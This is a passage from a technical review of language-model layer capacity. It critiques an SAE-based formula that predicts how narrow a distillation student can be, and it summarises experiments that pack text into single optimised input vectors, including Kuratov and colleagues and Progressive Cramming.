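All three widths are slightly above the teacher's own. Sarkar and Deka take this as evidence that the teacher uses superposition. But taken literally, their formula implies that the teacher has no room for some of the features the SAEs found in it. For layer 8, the paper gives about 7,400 active entries in its text but 234.9 in its table. With 7,400, the minimum width would be about 10,600.

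They then trained five students on about 490 million tokens each and used the layer 12 measurements to predict the results. The loss is the KL divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's and is zero for a perfect copy. It is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

| Student width | Parameters | Features kept, by the formula | Importance of dropped features | Observed loss (nats per token) |
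|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 18 million | 3,446 | 0.0795 | 1.320 |
| 256 | 45 million | 6,892 | 0.0400 | 1.008 |
| 512 | 127 million | 13,784 | 0.0111 | 0.733 |
| 768 | 247 million | 20,676 | 0.0016 | 0.652 |
| 1,024 | 405 million | 27,568 | 0.0001 | 0.586 |

The losses fall in the predicted order, but almost any theory would predict that wider students do better. The predictions are in units of SAE importance, so comparing their size with the losses requires a conversion. Sarkar and Deka fitted

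loss = 8.97 × prediction + 0.623

and got an R² of 0.993. The close fit is weak evidence for the theory, because it uses two free parameters for five points. A power law in the number of parameters also has two free parameters and takes no account of features. Fitted to the same students, it gives a loss of about 2.76/N^0.263, where N is the parameter count in millions, and its R² is also about 0.99.

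### Other sources of a loss floor

The widest student has the same architecture as the teacher, so its loss would be zero if it had the teacher's weights. Its loss of 0.586 must therefore come from training, perhaps from too few steps or too little text, and not from a limit on what its layers can hold. Sarkar and Deka call this loss an "architectural baseline" and attribute the narrower students' additional loss to geometry, but narrower students may also be harder to train. With the baseline set at 0.586, the formula predicts an additional loss of 0.014 for the student of width 768. The observed figure was 0.066, nearly five times as much.

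A second random seed changed the narrowest student's loss by only 0.24 percent, so the result is repeatable, though poor optimization could still explain it. Training the same student for 40,000 steps instead of 30,000 lowered its loss by 2.8 percent, so the loss had not quite leveled off at 30,000. All five students have 24 layers, so depth does not explain the differences between them.

The experiment doesn't control for parameter count, which rises 22-fold from the narrowest student to the widest. Narrowing the whole model also shrinks its feed-forward blocks and attention heads. As Adler and Shavit's bound suggests, a network can have room to store features but too few weights to compute them. Narrowing a single layer, or varying width at a fixed parameter count, would test storage more directly. The experiment also needs wider students, because all five are below the predicted minimum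 width of 1,065 and so can't show whether extra width stops helping there.

The students' extra loss could also come from the output matrix. A final vector of m numbers can produce only a limited range of score patterns across the vocabulary, however good the earlier layers are. *Why do small language models underperform?* (2024) attached output matrices of restricted rank to large pretrained models. Performance worsened noticeably when the rank fell below about 1,000, whatever the model's size. Four of the five students are narrower than that, so part of their extra loss could arise at the output even if their middle layers stored every feature.

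A narrow output may also slow learning. During training, the signal that corrects the earlier layers passes back through the output matrix, which compresses V numbers into m. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) reports that this step removes 95 to 99 percent of the signal's size, and that models with 2 billion parameters learned more slowly as the bottleneck narrowed. *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?* (Murugan, 2026) questions whether the loss does any harm, since the part of the signal that doesn't reach the earlier layers still trains the output matrix. None of the alternatives Murugan tested reliably improved on well-tuned standard training. The cause of the slower learning is disputed, but whatever the cause, it would make a narrow student look worse after a fixed number of steps.

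Sarkar and Deka also looked for lost features with linear probes for six properties, such as whether a text is in French or about sports. Their formula implies that the student of width 128 had dropped 88 percent of the teacher's features, but its probe accuracy differed from the teacher's by only 1.3 percentage points on average. They attribute this to each broad property drawing on hundreds of dictionary entries, enough of which survive. That is plausible, but it means the probes did not test the main prediction that features below a certain importance disappear. Sarkar and Deka leave tests of individual SAE features to future work.

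Finally, the predicted width is nearly proportional to k, which depends on the SAE's sparsity penalty. In the next table, n stays at 28,665 and only k changes.

| Active entries per token (k) | Predicted minimum width |
|---|---|
| 50 | 318 |
| 100 | 566 |
| 218 | 1,065 |
| 500 | 2,024 |

With 50 active entries, the formula would predict no geometric loss for the student of width 512. Doubling n while leaving k at 218 would raise the minimum width by only about 14 percent. The similar predictions for the three layers therefore only weakly support the theory, since SAEs trained with the same penalty had similar numbers of active entries. No independent group appears to have repeated the distillation experiment.

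### Packing text into one vector

Kuratov and colleagues freeze a model's weights and place one trainable vector in front of a text. They train a separate vector for each text, for up to 5,000 steps, to raise the probability that the model gives to each correct next token. At each position, the model also receives the correct earlier tokens as input (teacher forcing). They count a text as recovered if the model's top prediction is correct for at least 99 percent of the tokens.

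With one vector of 4,096 numbers, Llama-3.1-8B recovered passages of up to 1,568 tokens. To put this in context, Kuratov and colleagues calculate a theoretical maximum. If each number has b bits, the vector has m·b bits in total. Singling out one token from a vocabulary of size V takes up to log₂ V bits, so the number of tokens is at most

m·b / log₂ V

For this model, the vector has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits in total. With 128,256 possible tokens, each token takes up to 16.97 bits, so the vector can hold a maximum of 65,536/16.97, or about 3,862 tokens. The 1,568 recovered tokens are 41 percent of that maximum. But the model would have predicted some of them correctly without the vector. The additional correct tokens, an average of 1,094, are 28 percent of the maximum.

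The next table makes the same comparison for six models with a width of 2,048. The percentages are shares of each model's theoretical maximum, which is between 1,931 and 2,190 tokens.

| Model | Tokens gained, books | Share of maximum | Tokens gained, random words | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 132 | 6% | 129 | 6% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 158 | 8% | 144 | 7% |
| Mamba-1.4B | 349 | 17% | 283 | 13% |
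| Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B | 384 | 18% | 315 | 14% |
| OLMo-1B | 406 | 19% | 257 | 12% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 426 | 22% | 295 | 15% |

The two older models, OPT and Pythia, gain far fewer tokens than the newer ones, although all six vectors have the same length. Kuratov and colleagues suggest that better pretraining helps a model use more of the vector.

The random passages consist of words drawn from a list of 100,000. Llama-3.1-8B recovered up to 792 tokens of this text, about half as many as for books. Kuratov and colleagues also measured information gain, the amount by which the vector reduces the model's total uncertainty about a passage's tokens. It averaged 4,866 bits for books and 4,541 for random words, a much smaller difference than in token counts. When a passage was too long to recover fully, the vector still reduced the uncertainty by a roughly constant amount. The vector therefore seems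 to hold a limited amount of information, so more tokens fit when the text is predictable.

The gain of 4,866 bits is 7.4 percent of the 65,536 available in the vector, much less than the earlier figure of 28 percent, which was based on the token count. That calculation counted each additional token as 17 bits, but the vector supplied an average of about 4.4 bits for each one.

### Searching for better vectors

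Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) found a problem with the 99 percent standard in *Progressive Cramming*. In one set of tests on three Llama models, about 99 percent of tokens were correct under teacher forcing, but less than 1 percent were correct when the models had to generate the text from the vector alone. The few errors under teacher forcing were mostly in the first two tokens, and during generation everything after an early mistake builds on the wrong text.

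To avoid this, Tarasov and colleagues start with a single token and adjust the vector until the model reproduces it. They then add one token at a time, continuing from the current vector, and stop when they can't get the model to reproduce every token within a fixed number of steps. With this method, Llama-3.1-8B reproduced an average of 1,438 tokens without error, only modestly fewer than in the original, less strict test.

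The comparison between older and newer models is less secure. In tests on ten passages, Pythia-1.4B reached 188 tokens at the learning rate Kuratov and colleagues had used, the lowest result of any rate tested. Changing only the rate raised this to 558, more than the 402 tokens that the newer Llama-3.2-1B reached at the only rate reported for it. Some of the gap that Kuratov and colleagues attribute to pretraining may come from how well their search suited each model.

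Another experiment restricted the search to a 256-dimensional subspace, learned along with the vector. This raised the result for SmolLM2-1.7B from 335 tokens to 957. Every vector in the subspace was also available to the unrestricted search, so the gain came from finding better vectors, not from added capacity. The token counts in these experiments are therefore lower limits on what a vector can hold.

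Recovery also depends on the layers that read the vector. Tarasov and colleagues cut Qwen3-8B down to its first few layers, retrained it briefly and repeated the test. The shortened model recovered 119 tokens with one layer, 180 with two, 304 with four and 625 with eight, compared with 774 for the full 36-layer model. The width was the same each time, so the increase must come from better decoding. SmolLM2-1.7B did not follow this pattern, recovering 455 tokens with eight layers but only 335 with all 24.

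The preceding text helps with decoding too. Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, removed that text and had the model produce every token in a single pass. The input was one trained vector followed by repeated copies of a second. Llama-3.1-8B recovered up to 724 tokens of natural text and 512 of random text at 99 percent accuracy. With only one trained vector, copied to every position, a smaller Llama model could not reliably recover even two tokens. Larger Llama models recovered more text, but Pythia models with 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters all performed about the same.

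### Optimized vectors and ordinary activations

A trained vector can make a model reproduce a text without representing it as the model normally would. Tarasov and colleagues tested this on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which the model chooses the best continuation of a short passage. They placed a vector encoding the passage in front of the passage itself, so the model lost no information, but Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy still fell from 62 to 41 percent. On a test that required written answers, such vectors reduced accuracy to almost zero, while a random vector did little harm.

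They then blocked the model's later positions from reading the vector at selected layers. Blocking access at the first several layers restored accuracy on HellaSwag but destroyed the model's ability to reproduce the text. The same early computations that recover the text also disrupt the model's normal processing. An ordinary activation has to support later predictions, so the amount of text a model can reproduce from an optimized vector is a poor measure of how much a layer holds in normal use.

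The vectors for a single text also vary widely. Kuratov and colleagues repeated the search from different random starting points and almost never found two vectors for the same text with a cosine similarity above 0.8. Points on the line between two successful vectors did not reproduce the text perfectly. These results make it harder to interpret a vector as a sum of the model's usual features for that text.

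### Information capacity and feature count

The number of recoverable tokens measures information, and very different numbers of features can carry the same amount of information. The 4,866 bits in Llama-3.1-8B's vector amount to about 1.2 bits per dimension. A layer with one feature per dimension, each with three distinguishable values, could carry 6,492 bits without superposition. A layer with a million on/off features could carry 4,866 bits with about 380 active at once. The token experiments are consistent with both, so they don't provide an estimate of n or k.

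Bereska and colleagues connect the two kinds of capacity through rate–distortion theory, which describes the minimum information needed for a given accuracy. In their account, width limits the information a layer can carry, and superposition arises when the best use of that information requires more features than neurons. They treat the average activity of an SAE entry as its information cost. This is more an analogy than a conversion, because doubling all activations would double this average without adding any information.

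The two measures differ widely for Pythia-410M. The input vectors that Kuratov and colleagues trained for it supplied 431 bits for books and 630 for random words. In Sarkar and Deka's SAE for layer 12, an average of 218 out of 28,665 entries were active on each token, and specifying which 218 could take about 1,840 bits. The true figure would be lower if some entries tend to occur together, or if several entries represent parts of one feature. The search for input vectors may also have missed better ones, and it tested the model's input rather than layer 12. Both measurements could therefore be right, but they differ too much for one to substitute directly for the other.
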